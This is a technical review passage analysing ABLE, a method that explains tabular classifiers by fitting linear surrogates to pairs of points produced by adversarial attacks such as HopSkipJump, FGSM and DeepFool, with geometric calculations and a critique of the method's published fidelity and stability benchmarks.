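The line from the input can also be perpendicular to the boundary at a point that is not the nearest one. In Brendel and colleagues' experiments, ten runs of the Boundary Attack on the same image ended at two places that were similarly far from it. If HopSkipJump behaves the same way, two random seeds could produce different normals and therefore different explanations.

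### The number of queries

Chen and colleagues use 100 × √t probes in iteration t, so the estimate becomes more precise as the attack proceeds. An attack takes about 840 probes over 5 iterations and about 24,000 over 50. With 14 features, bisection adds only about six queries per iteration. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image recognition interface allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the 5-iteration attack would take half a minute and the 50-iteration attack 13 minutes.

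On CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet classifier, the median distance between the input and HopSkipJump's adversarial example was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's distances were 2.78, 2.34 and 0.27. So an attack that stops after 1,000 queries tends to reach the boundary far from the boundary point nearest the input. Tables have far fewer features than images, so fewer queries may be enough, but Khadka and colleagues do not report how many iterations or queries their HopSkipJump attacks used.

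Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest that classified handwritten digits after converting each of the 784 pixels to black or white. With the more robust of two conversion thresholds, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

ABLE could skip the reverse attack here too. HopSkipJump's final bisection ends with two points on opposite sides of the boundary, at most D/d^1.5 apart, but the algorithm returns only the one classified differently from the original input. Keeping both would give ABLE an adversarial pair without a second full set of probes.

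### Reading the estimate as an explanation

HopSkipJump estimates the boundary normal only to choose its next step, but the estimate could also serve as an explanation without a surrogate. This would differ little from fitting a surrogate, because the estimate with a baseline is the difference between the averages of two labelled groups of points, which is about the simplest linear classifier possible. ABLE could also train its surrogate on the probes as well as the pairs, since the probes are labelled points on both sides of the boundary.

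The precision depends on the final set of probes. With 14 features and five iterations, the typical error is 17 degrees even if the boundary is flat. Reducing it to 5 degrees would take about 2,700 probes at the final point.

The line from the input to the boundary point gives a second estimate of the normal without extra queries, because the two directions coincide once the attack has converged. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the attack stopped too early or used too few probes. A short adversarial perturbation is only weak evidence of a good explanation. In the loan example, the boundary point at distance 4.72 is only 6% further away than the nearest one, but the line to it is 19 degrees off the normal. Its components are in the ratio 1 to −1, so it would give income and debt equal importance when debt should count twice as much.

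Tree ensembles are also a problem because they usually split on one feature at a time, which makes the boundary a set of flat faces, each perpendicular to one feature axis. Short probes around a point on one face assign all the importance to a single feature, while longer probes average over several faces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the "gradient direction" needs another definition for such a model. Without one, the explanation depends partly on the probe length.

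### Newer label-only attacks

*GuidedRay* (2026) divides the label-only attacks since the Boundary Attack into those that estimate the local boundary, such as HopSkipJump, those that optimise a search direction, and those that exploit the boundary's geometry. Much of this work tries to reduce the number of queries, and estimating normals is an obvious target because it typically takes many (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, 2026).

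RayS, one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues review, considers only directions in which every feature changes by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the signs of whole blocks of features and keeps a change if it brings the boundary closer. They prove that, with enough queries, attacks of this type approach the sign vector that FGSM computes from the gradient. Their own attack adds a better starting direction, derived from the frequencies in the image, and is meant to work well even with fewer than 100 queries.

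Such an attack may reach the boundary with few queries, but its direction is a poor explanation because a sign vector shows which way each feature pushes the prediction, not how strongly. The attack can also succeed when the direction is inaccurate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recovering the signs of the top 20–30% of the gradient components was enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time. RayS also works only for untargeted attacks (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025), so it could not perform ABLE's reverse attack when there are more than two classes.

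Other recent attacks keep the random probes but change the space or the weights. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) averages signed probes in a latent space, an internal representation of images, so the normal it estimates does not directly assign importance to individual pixels. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) weights each probe by how much it changes the class probabilities instead of by +1 or −1. This requires access to the probabilities, as LIME does, and when they are available it makes little sense to reduce them to labels.

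Kazoom and colleagues designed their attack for tabular data. They warn that HopSkipJump needs careful adaptation there to keep categorical features valid. On a credit card approval dataset, their attack succeeded against 95.8% of inputs for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and 95.9% for a random forest, using all 10 allowed iterations in both cases. On Titanic passenger data, it succeeded every time, after an average of 6.4 iterations for XGBoost and 5.7 for the random forest. They do not give total query counts, and one iteration is not necessarily one query.

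Using the attack for explanation is also circular, because it chooses which features to change by their SHAP values, and those values are already a local explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. The attack's adversarial examples therefore differ from the input mostly in features that SHAP ranks highly, and a surrogate fitted to them would tend to repeat SHAP's ranking.

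## What geometry says about fitting a line to attack samples

When the boundary is flat, geometry alone determines which direction a surrogate finds, whether it is fitted to random noise or to attack pairs. Results below without a named paper are elementary calculations, not published findings. Most of these calculations use the linear classifier from the earlier example, with weights (3, 1, 0.1) and an input 0.616 from the boundary.

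### How often random noise crosses the boundary

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature also has standard deviation σ along the boundary normal, however many features there are. A noisy copy therefore crosses a flat boundary at distance m with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The formula gives these values for m = 0.616:

| σ | Chance of crossing | Expected crossings in 5,000 points |
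|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 545 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 1,345 |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula in reverse. For each picture, they found the noise level at which an image classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, calculated how far away a flat boundary would be, and compared this distance with that of the nearest error PGD could find. Most pictures were close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the classifier label a picture "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found an error at 0.189. So the flat approximation works fairly well for image networks, although the paper did not test it on tabular data.

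The noise moves a sample much further than an attack. In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear model with 3,072 inputs misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The typical noise vector has length 5.54, but the boundary is only 0.23 away. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, if the boundaries are flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction, where d is the number of features.

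Even five crossings in 5,000 points help to estimate the direction of the normal, because a point that crosses has gone unusually far along it, 3.4σ on average, while its movement parallel to the boundary is ordinary noise. With three features, the line from the average uncrossed point to the average crossed point is typically 11 degrees off the normal. At the same distance and σ, it is 26 degrees off with 14 features and 44 degrees off with 54. Raising σ to 0.5 reduces the error with 14 features to about 5 degrees. On a flat boundary, wider noise therefore gives a good estimate of the normal without any attack, even if the model returns only labels. Wide noise becomes a problem when the boundary is curved, as in Laugel and colleagues' half-moons experiment.

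### Probabilities show the slope without a crossing

A surrogate fitted to probabilities doesn't need any crossings. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a simplified LIME that draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary least-squares regression, with no bins, distance weights or penalty. They proved that, with enough samples, the coefficients converge to

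Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy, f(a) is the model's output and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This vector equals the average gradient of f over the noise. It is also what SmoothGrad, a gradient-based explanation method, computes by averaging gradients at noisy copies.

Suppose the three-feature classifier converts its score to a probability p with the logistic function. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the weight vector, so it points along the boundary normal everywhere. With σ = 0.2, the regression converges to coefficients of about (0.345, 0.115, 0.011), in the correct ratio of 30 to 10 to 1. The same 5,000 points are enough for an accurate estimate, even though only five of them cross the boundary.

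The result does not carry over to LIME's default settings. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that for a linear model, each coefficient of LIME with bins is proportional to that feature's weight. But the factor differs between features because it depends on the kernel width and on the edges of the bin that contains the input. For some kernel widths the factor is zero, so an important feature disappears from the explanation. *s-LIME* (2022) gives an example in which LIME's distance weights lead to an estimate far from the model's gradient.

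Straddling points therefore matter most when only labels are available, or when the model bends between the input and the boundary. Suppose, for example, that the score is the smaller of 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃ and x₃ + 1. At the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), the two expressions equal 1.95 and 1.5, so only the third feature affects the score. The nearest part of the boundary is 0.616 away, and its normal points along (3, 1, 0.1). A regression on probabilities with σ = 0.05 gives nearly all the weight to the third feature, which matters least at that part of the boundary.

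This explanation correctly shows what would change the probability slightly, but it doesn't show the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

Gradient attacks can go wrong here too. DeepFool starts from the same local slope, lowers only the third feature and arrives at x₃ = −1. This is part of the boundary, but it is 1.5 away, more than twice as far as the nearest part. With ABLE's radius of 0.2, about 16% of the starting points lie on the other side of the bend, and DeepFool reaches the nearest part from those. From the rest, it reaches x₃ = −1. HopSkipJump does not follow gradients, so it has a better chance of finding the nearest part.

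### Two limiting cases for attack pairs

With ART's default setting, FGSM moves all features by the same amount, so on the three-feature classifier every forward attack moves in the direction (−1, −1, −1) and every reverse attack in the direction (1, 1, 1). Under a limit on Euclidean length, the steepest step would follow the gradient instead, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) explains.

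When the noise radius is very small, all the starting points are close to the input and need the same budgets, 0.5 forward and 0.3 back. The surrogate's training data is then two copies of one small cloud of points, the second shifted from the first by 0.3 in every feature. If this shift is large compared with the cloud's width, the fitted weights tend to (1, 1, 1), which is 42 degrees from the true normal. These weights don't rank the features, because the third gets as much weight as the first when it should get a thirtieth as much.

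The 42-degree angle is specific to this example. The sign vector would be the exact normal if all the true weights had the same size, and about 75 degrees off if one of 14 features had nearly all the weight.

In the opposite case, the starting points are spread out and the two points in each pair are very close together, for example after bisection. The points then form two thin sheets, one on each side of the boundary. Any plane that separates the sheets must be almost parallel to them, so the surrogate recovers the true normal whatever the attack direction. This only works if the pairs are spread along the boundary in every direction, which requires at least as many pairs as features.

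A formula connects the two cases if the surrogate is the maximum-margin separator, the plane with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Let W be the pair width and φ the angle between the attack step and the normal. Let L be how far the pairs spread along the boundary in the direction in which the attack drifts sideways. If all the forward points lie exactly on a flat boundary and there are many of them, the surrogate is exactly right as long as W sin φ is at most L. For wider pairs, its error θ is given by

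tan θ = (W sin φ − L)/(W cos φ)

In the example, φ is 42 degrees. A radius of 0.2 makes L about 0.53, because the slanted steps stretch the sphere's projection onto the boundary.

| Pair width W | Error of the maximum-margin separator |
|---|---|
| up to 0.81 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 22° |
| 3 | 33° |
| 10 | 39° |

### Where ABLE's growing budget falls

ABLE's FGSM pairs lie between these limits and are 0.52 wide in the three-feature example. The forward points are not exactly on the boundary, because the budget grows in steps of 0.1 and ends between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the starting point. In a separate calculation with these budgets, the maximum-margin direction is still the true normal, provided the sphere is densely sampled.

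With 14 features, as in Adult Income, the pairs are closer to the wide limit, because they are at least 1.12 wide and the sphere of starting points is only 0.4 across. The starting points' distances to a flat boundary also differ by only about 0.05. If the true weights look like draws from a normal distribution, raising the budget by 0.1 moves a point about 0.3 towards the boundary, so nearly all the starting points need the same budget. The fitted weights should then be close to the sign vector, which is typically 37 degrees from the true weights in this case.

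Khadka and colleagues do not vary the pair width, and no later study appears to have tested it against the spread of the starting points. A direct test would use a linear target model with known weights and measure the angle between those weights and the surrogate's. If the surrogate were accurate with 14 features and FGSM, either the library was measuring budgets in Euclidean length or this calculation leaves out something important.

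Euclidean minimum-norm attacks avoid the problem when the boundary is flat. They step along the boundary's normal, so the surrogate has the correct direction however wide the pairs are. This holds even for etDF with a 95% confidence threshold, which produces pairs 1.86 wide in the example.

On real networks, DeepFool's steps are less exact. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool on a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. The smallest perturbation has to be perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it reaches it, but many of DeepFool's were not. Most were also too long, and still changed the label after being shortened by almost 10%. Their method, also called SuperDeepFool, repeatedly turns the perturbation towards the boundary's normal. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, it reduced the median length from 0.15 to 0.10, but used 32 gradient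 computations instead of 14.

A slanted DeepFool step does little harm if each pair is narrow compared with the spread of the pairs, because the two sheets then determine the direction. The slant matters more for etDF with a high confidence threshold, because its pairs are wide.

### Why the fit has a direction but no steepness

If the boundary is flat, a plane can perfectly separate the points of all the pairs. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, because doubling a separating plane's weights and intercept leaves the plane where it is but brings every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the loss. So the weights can grow without limit.

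Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent, the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, while its length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. This happens because points far from the separating plane soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the nearest points determine its direction.

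Convergence is very slow, with the error in direction shrinking only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps for almost all datasets. In the theorem, the intercept is one more weight, so the solution can differ slightly from the usual maximum-margin separator. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

The slow convergence matters for ABLE's FGSM pairs. If gradient descent starts from zero, its first step points along the difference between the averages of the two classes. In the three-feature example, that direction is (1, 1, 1), because every reverse attack took the same step. The surrogate therefore starts 42 degrees off the true normal and only gradually turns towards it. Stopping training early gives the surrogate the sign vector's error, even though the pairs contain enough information to avoid it.

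A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, and the error grows as the pairs get narrower. A common default adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the summed loss. With this penalty, a fit to 151 FGSM pairs from the example, bisected to a width of 0.008, has a direction about 18 degrees off and gives the third feature a third of the first feature's weight instead of a thirtieth. Bisection should therefore be used with a much weaker penalty. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that the fitted direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, but with a fixed penalty it generally does not. Khadka and colleagues do not report their solver or penalty.

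None of this gives the surrogate the right steepness. Multiplying all the target model's weights by ten doesn't move the boundary or change the steps FGSM and DeepFool take, so ABLE gets the same pairs with the same labels and fits the same surrogate. But the target model's probability at the input rises from 0.88 to more than 0.99999, and one surrogate cannot match both values.

The surrogate can be too steep or too flat. The DeepFool pair in the example is 0.013 wide. A surrogate would have to be about 150 times as steep as the target model to assign the pair's two points probabilities of 5% and 95%. With the default penalty and 151 such pairs, the surrogate is too flat and gives the input a probability of 0.64. With 51 pairs, the probability is 0.55 because the penalty is stronger relative to the summed loss. The number of pairs therefore changes the surrogate's probabilities even when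 its direction is correct.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent run to convergence on separable data can produce badly wrong probabilities, while stopping at the right time makes them approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. The theorems concern noisy labels and models with more parameters than data points. ABLE has noiseless labels and more pairs than features, so the remedy does not transfer directly. The ideal stopping time also depends on the true parameters, and it can't be estimated from attack pairs because they contain no information about the target model's steepness.

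Steepness does not affect the ratios between the coefficients, so a reader who only wants to know which features matter most can ignore it. Steepness is important to anyone who reads a coefficient as a change in probability or measures fidelity by comparing probabilities. If the target model returns probabilities, a simple correction is to keep the fitted direction, calculate each point's position along it, and fit one slope and one intercept to the model's probabilities.

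### Curved boundaries

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes how a boundary looks like a paraboloid near any point where it is smooth. The paraboloid's shape depends on the principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary. In a direction with curvature κ, a line fitted to points spread evenly around the boundary point nearest to the input has the correct slope, because the errors on the two sides cancel. If the points are centred a distance t away from that nearest point, the line is tilted by arctan(κt).

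Off-centre pairs are therefore a bigger problem than spread-out ones. The bisected FGSM pair in the example ended 0.55 from the boundary point nearest to the input. On a boundary with curvature 0.5, that offset would tilt the surrogate by about 15 degrees.

The same noise radius also covers more of the boundary when the boundary curves around the input than when it curves away. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the input is 0.6 away from it. If the input is inside the circle, starting points within 0.2 of the input have nearest boundary points on an arc of 30 degrees to either side. If it is outside, the arc is only 7 degrees to either side, so the samples cover about a quarter as much of the boundary.

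Curvature can also make it impossible to separate the pairs with a line. The 30-degree arc departs from a straight line by 0.13, so no line can separate pairs much narrower than that if they cover the whole arc. Logistic regression then has a finite best solution, but its steepness depends on the curvature and the pair width, and it still doesn't depend on the target model's probabilities.

Most of what is known about the curvature of decision boundaries comes from images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the boundary near natural images and found that most were close to zero. The boundary curved noticeably in only a few directions, many of them shared between images. Near such images, a linear surrogate should be accurate in most directions, with its errors concentrated in the few curved ones.

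For networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, curvature depends on scale. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of such a network's boundary is zero or undefined everywhere, because the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. Pairs spread over a single piece give that piece's normal, while pairs spread over many pieces give an average. Six of Khadka and colleagues' 18 target models are ReLU networks with two hidden layers, so what the explanation describes for these models depends partly on the noise radius.

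In Khadka and colleagues' experiments, average fidelity with 150 noisy copies fell from 0.908 to 0.890 as the radius grew from 0.2 to 1.0. They attribute the fall to regions where a linear approximation is less accurate, which is what curvature would cause. But the radius also sets the region in which they measure fidelity, so the score may have fallen because the test became harder, even if the surrogates were no worse.

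### Inputs with several boundary segments nearby

Khadka and colleagues' definition of the local decision boundary works badly when two segments of the boundary are almost equally close to the input. Suppose a bank refuses applicants if either of two standardised features is below zero, and an applicant has 0.5 on both. Half of the DeepFool pairs straddle one segment and half straddle the other. The surrogate therefore gives the two features equal weight, even though only one feature matters on each segment.

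If the applicant's second value rises to 0.6, the first segment is clearly nearer, but with a radius of 0.2, about 38% of the pairs still end up at the other segment. Adding 12 irrelevant features lowers this share to about 9%, because the noise then moves the two relevant features less. Some mixing of pairs from both segments makes the explanation more stable, since the weights change gradually as the applicant's values change, but the surrogate then describes neither segment accurately.

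A linear fit does worse when the boundary has two segments on opposite sides of the input. Suppose the bank approves only applicants whose first feature is between −1 and 1. For an approved applicant at 0, the forward points lie beyond both ends of this range and the reverse points lie just inside them. Both classes have the same average value of the feature, so its fitted weight is close to zero, although the feature alone decides the outcome. LIME has the same problem if the approval probability peaks in the middle, because a single linear model can't describe a range with two ends.

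With more than two classes, the segments may lead to different classes. An attack on Ford and colleagues' ImageNet picture of a panda reached "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. ABLE's softmax surrogate can represent both of these boundaries, but not two segments that lead to the same class, as in the bank examples. For those, one could group the pairs by location and fit a surrogate to each group, but the explanation would then be several lists of weights instead of one.

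## Benchmark evidence on fidelity and stability

The calculations in the previous section assume boundaries with simple shapes, which trained networks rarely have. The only published test of ABLE on trained networks appears to be the benchmark in Khadka and colleagues' own paper.

### The experiment

They used six datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers often use for benchmarks.

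| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | whether a customer will default | 30,000 | 23 | 2 |
| Adult Income | income bracket | 48,842 | 14 | 2 |
| Breast Cancer | malignant or benign tumour | 569 | 30 | 2 |
| Mushroom | poisonous or edible | 8,124 | 22 | 2 |
| Car Evaluation | how acceptable a car is to buyers | 1,728 | 6 | 4 |
| Covertype | type of forest cover | 581,012 | 54 | 7 |

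The benchmark used 18 target models, with three neural networks trained on each dataset. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network with two hidden layers. TabNet selects a few features to use at each of several steps, and TabTransformer applies the attention mechanism of language models to the columns of a table. Accuracy on held-out data ranged from 0.994 for TabNet on Mushroom to 0.715 for TabTransformer on Car Evaluation. The latter is hardly better than always predicting the most common class, which covers 70% of the cars.

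For each dataset, Khadka and colleagues explained 100 randomly chosen test inputs, repeated this with 10 random seeds and averaged the results. They ran ABLE with each of its four attacks, using a radius of 0.2 and 150 starting points. They compared it with LIME, GLIME, US-LIME (which focuses sampling on points where the target model's predictions are uncertain) and CALIME (which accounts for causal links between features).

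### Fidelity

Khadka and colleagues measure fidelity with the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f(x) is the target model's probability at a test point, g(x) is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the average of f over the test points. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that predicts f̄ at every point scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

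The first column of figures below gives the reported averages over all 18 target models, and the next three break them down by network type. The last column counts the target models on which that version of ABLE, taken alone, beat all four competitors.

| Method | All 18 | MLP | TabNet | TabTransformer | Beats every competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 15 |
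| ABLE with etDF | 0.898 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 14 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 13 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 12 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 | |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.44 | |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.43 | |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.43 | |

Khadka and colleagues report that ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 cases, but they use the best of ABLE's four versions for each target model. Someone who uses ABLE has to choose an attack beforehand, so the slightly lower counts in the last column are a better guide to what to expect.

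Some of the wins are very narrow, such as PGD's 0.890 against CALIME's 0.888 with TabNet on Breast Cancer. Khadka and colleagues report only averages, without the spread between seeds, so readers cannot tell whether such a small difference would recur in a second run.

Other differences are very large. For the MLP on Covertype, ABLE with PGD scored 0.972, while LIME scored 0.026 and GLIME 0.023. ABLE with PGD still leads LIME when this model is excluded, with an average of 0.90 compared with 0.53.

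ABLE does worst on TabNet. It has 18 losses in the table (three for PGD, four for etDF, five for FGSM and six for HopSkipJump), and 15 of them are on TabNet. For TabNet on Adult Income, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE 0.874; on Car Evaluation, US-LIME scored 0.907 and the best version of ABLE 0.853. Khadka and colleagues suggest that small perturbations are hard to find for a model as complex as TabNet. That may explain ABLE's lower scores, but it can't explain why LIME's average rises from 0.42 on the MLPs to 0.66 on TabNet. Perhaps TabNet's output is closer to linear across the wide region that LIME samples.

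### Radius and number of starting points

Before the main comparison, Khadka and colleagues tried 20 combinations of radius and number of starting points. The number of starting points mattered more than the radius. At a radius of 0.2, average fidelity rose from 0.840 with 50 starting points to 0.870 with 75, 0.889 with 100 and 0.908 with 150. This is probably partly because 50 starting points and the input itself give only 51 pairs, too few to determine a direction among Covertype's 54 features.

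Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 1.0 had little effect, lowering fidelity by less than 0.02 regardless of the number of starting points. Khadka and colleagues chose a radius of 0.2 and 150 starting points, the smallest radius and the largest number they tested, so the best settings may lie outside the tested range.

The trial and the main comparison both average over the four attacks and the 18 target models, so they should agree at the chosen settings. However, the trial gives 0.908, while the four averages in the main comparison have a mean of 0.88. This gap is larger than the whole effect of the radius, and different test inputs might account for it.

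Khadka and colleagues chose ABLE's settings using the same score as the comparison, and they describe no such tuning for the competitors. This gives ABLE a slight advantage, but it can't explain the result, because even the worst of the 20 combinations of settings averaged 0.827.

### Each method has its own test points

A more serious problem is that the test points differ between methods. Khadka and colleagues drew each competitor's test points using that competitor's own sampling procedure. LIME's score therefore measures how well its linear surrogate fits the target model on LIME's sample, while ABLE's score measures how well its surrogate fits on different points.

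R² is particularly sensitive to this because it divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the target model's probabilities over the test points. For example, a surrogate that is wrong by 0.05 at every point has an R² of 0.97 if those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.31 if the standard deviation is 0.06.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes an experiment that fitted 500 surrogates for every radius, each to a fresh sample from a sphere around the same input. Both the accuracy scores and the coefficients changed with the radius. LIME's default sampler for tabular data covers the whole range of the training data, and a single linear model is unlikely to approximate a neural network well over that range. The low scores in the benchmark may therefore reflect the width of the range more than LIME's accuracy near the input.

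Other researchers have avoided the problem. Laugel and colleagues chose their test neighbourhood after fitting the surrogate and used it only for evaluation, so the sample used to fit the surrogate did not affect it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures the root mean squared error on 50,000 points within a set radius of the input. This measure has no denominator that changes with the sample, but where the target model is flat, even a constant surrogate scores well because its errors are small.

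### Which points ABLE is tested on

It is also unclear which points Khadka and colleagues used to measure ABLE's own fidelity. They split the noisy copies of each input into a training set and an evaluation set, build adversarial pairs from the training set, and measure fidelity on the evaluation set. Read literally, this means the test points are noisy copies about 0.2 from the input. But they also write that the competitors' test points come "similarly" from each method's sampling procedure, and ABLE's procedure ends with adversarial pairs. They may have attacked the evaluation copies too and measured fidelity on the resulting pairs.

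The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the scores. For the three-feature linear classifier from the earlier sections, with a noise radius of 0.2, the probabilities at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of only 0.04, so a surrogate needs a typical error below 0.013 to reach an R² of 0.9. The surrogate fitted to 151 DeepFool pairs in the previous section has the right direction but the wrong steepness, and its R² on the noisy copies is about −30. Other surrogates might get the steepness right by luck, but an average R² near 0.9 over 18 networks would be surprising.

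A high score can be much easier to get on pairs. If both attacks continue until the target model is 95% confident, its probabilities are 0.05 on one side of the boundary and 0.95 on the other. A surrogate could then be wrong by 0.14 at every point and still score 0.9. Any surrogate that confidently separates the two sides would score well, even if its direction is inaccurate.

Narrow pairs would make the test even harder. The plain DeepFool pair in the example has probabilities of 0.490 and 0.500, so an error of 0.002 is enough to push R² below 0.9. A test on pairs could therefore give lower scores to the attacks that locate the boundary most precisely. The benchmark ranking is compatible with this. PGD, which can keep raising the loss after it has crossed the boundary, comes first, and HopSkipJump, which finishes with a bisection, comes last. Khadka and colleagues give nearly the opposite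 explanation, that PGD and etDF score well because gradients help them find points closer to the boundary. Measuring the pair widths would distinguish between the two explanations.

The printed formula could also be read as pooling many inputs into one R², because it sums over x in x_test, the symbol for the input being explained. If Khadka and colleagues did this, the target model's probabilities would range from confident refusals to confident approvals, and each surrogate would only need to be roughly right near its own input for R² to be high. They also do not state which class's probability they use in the formula for the datasets with four and seven classes.

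Khadka and colleagues name a public GitHub repository for their tool. If it contains an evaluation script, that would settle the matter more reliably than inference from the scores.

### LIME and CALIME in other benchmarks

The competitors' scores can be compared with those in papers independent of ABLE. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduced CALIME because random noise can produce synthetic people with impossible combinations of attributes. In its example, LIME explains a 24-year-old's refused loan partly by using synthetic 24-year-olds who hold doctorates.

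CALIME first runs a causal discovery algorithm on reference data to infer which features influence which others. To make a sample point, it draws new values for some features that have no causes among the others, then uses regression models to recalculate the features that depend on them. If age influences education, the education level changes only when the age does, and by a plausible amount. After that, CALIME continues like LIME.

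Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, also measured LIME's R² on perturbed points around the input. Their target model was a network with four hidden layers. All three papers report results for Breast Cancer:

| Benchmark | Target model | LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadka and colleagues | MLP | 0.236 | 0.911 |
| Khadka and colleagues | TabNet | 0.388 | 0.888 |
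| Khadka and colleagues | TabTransformer | 0.501 | 0.879 |
| Cinquini and Guidotti | summary comparison | 0.650 | 0.726 |
| Cinquini and Guidotti | neural network, all 30 features | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | four-layer network | 0.527 | |

LIME's fidelity on a single dataset thus ranges from 0.24 to 0.65, depending on the target model and the settings. Khadka and colleagues' figures are low but not implausible. On Covertype, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also got a low fidelity for LIME, 0.362, but this is far above the 0.026 that Khadka and colleagues report for their MLP.

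Wide sampling is a likelier cause of such a figure than a badly chosen kernel width. The width could in principle be responsible, since Tan and colleagues found that LIME's R² was almost zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and Khadka and colleagues do not report the width they used. But GLIME was designed to solve that problem, so if the width were the cause, GLIME should have scored much better than LIME. In the benchmark, the two are within 0.06 of each other on every target model.

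With a neural network and all 30 features, Cinquini and Guidotti report an R² of 0.41 for CALIME, their own method, slightly below LIME's, whereas Khadka and colleagues report about 0.9 for CALIME. Differences between the networks could contribute to this gap. The test points could also contribute, since both papers score CALIME on points from its own generator. If the target model is nearly linear over those points, R² rises even though the explanation is no better.

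Cinquini and Guidotti also warn that CALIME works only on continuous features. By Khadka and colleagues' description, Breast Cancer is the only one of the six datasets without categorical features. On that dataset, ABLE with PGD averages 0.943 and CALIME 0.893, a much smaller gap than across all 18 target models, where they average 0.906 and 0.612. Feature type does not fully explain the difference, because CALIME also averages 0.84 on Mushroom, where all the features are categorical. Still, most of the results in CALIME's overall average come from data it was not designed for.

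### Stability

To measure stability, Khadka and colleagues added a little random noise to each test input once and explained both the original and the noisy version. They then compared the two sets of top five features, A and B, using the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which ignores the features' order and the size of their coefficients. They do not state how large the noise was or, for problems with more than two classes, which class's weights they ranked.

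The table gives the reported averages, followed by averages recalculated without the MLP on Covertype.

| Method | Reported average | Without the MLP on Covertype |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.932 | 0.939 |
| ABLE with etDF | 0.928 | 0.934 |
| ABLE with PGD | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| GLIME | 0.903 | 0.940 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| US-LIME | 0.880 | 0.902 |
| LIME | 0.878 | 0.911 |
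| CALIME | 0.435 | 0.472 |

The reported averages contain some small errors. The 18 individual scores for FGSM average 0.943, not the reported 0.932, and those for CALIME average 0.462. Neither correction changes the ranking of the methods.

Khadka and colleagues write that all four versions of ABLE were more stable on average than the competitors, but the HopSkipJump version's average is slightly below GLIME's. The other three versions' lead also depends heavily on one target model, the MLP on Covertype, for which FGSM scored a perfect 1.000, LIME 0.311 and GLIME 0.273. Without that model, GLIME's average matches FGSM's, and LIME's is higher than HopSkipJump's.

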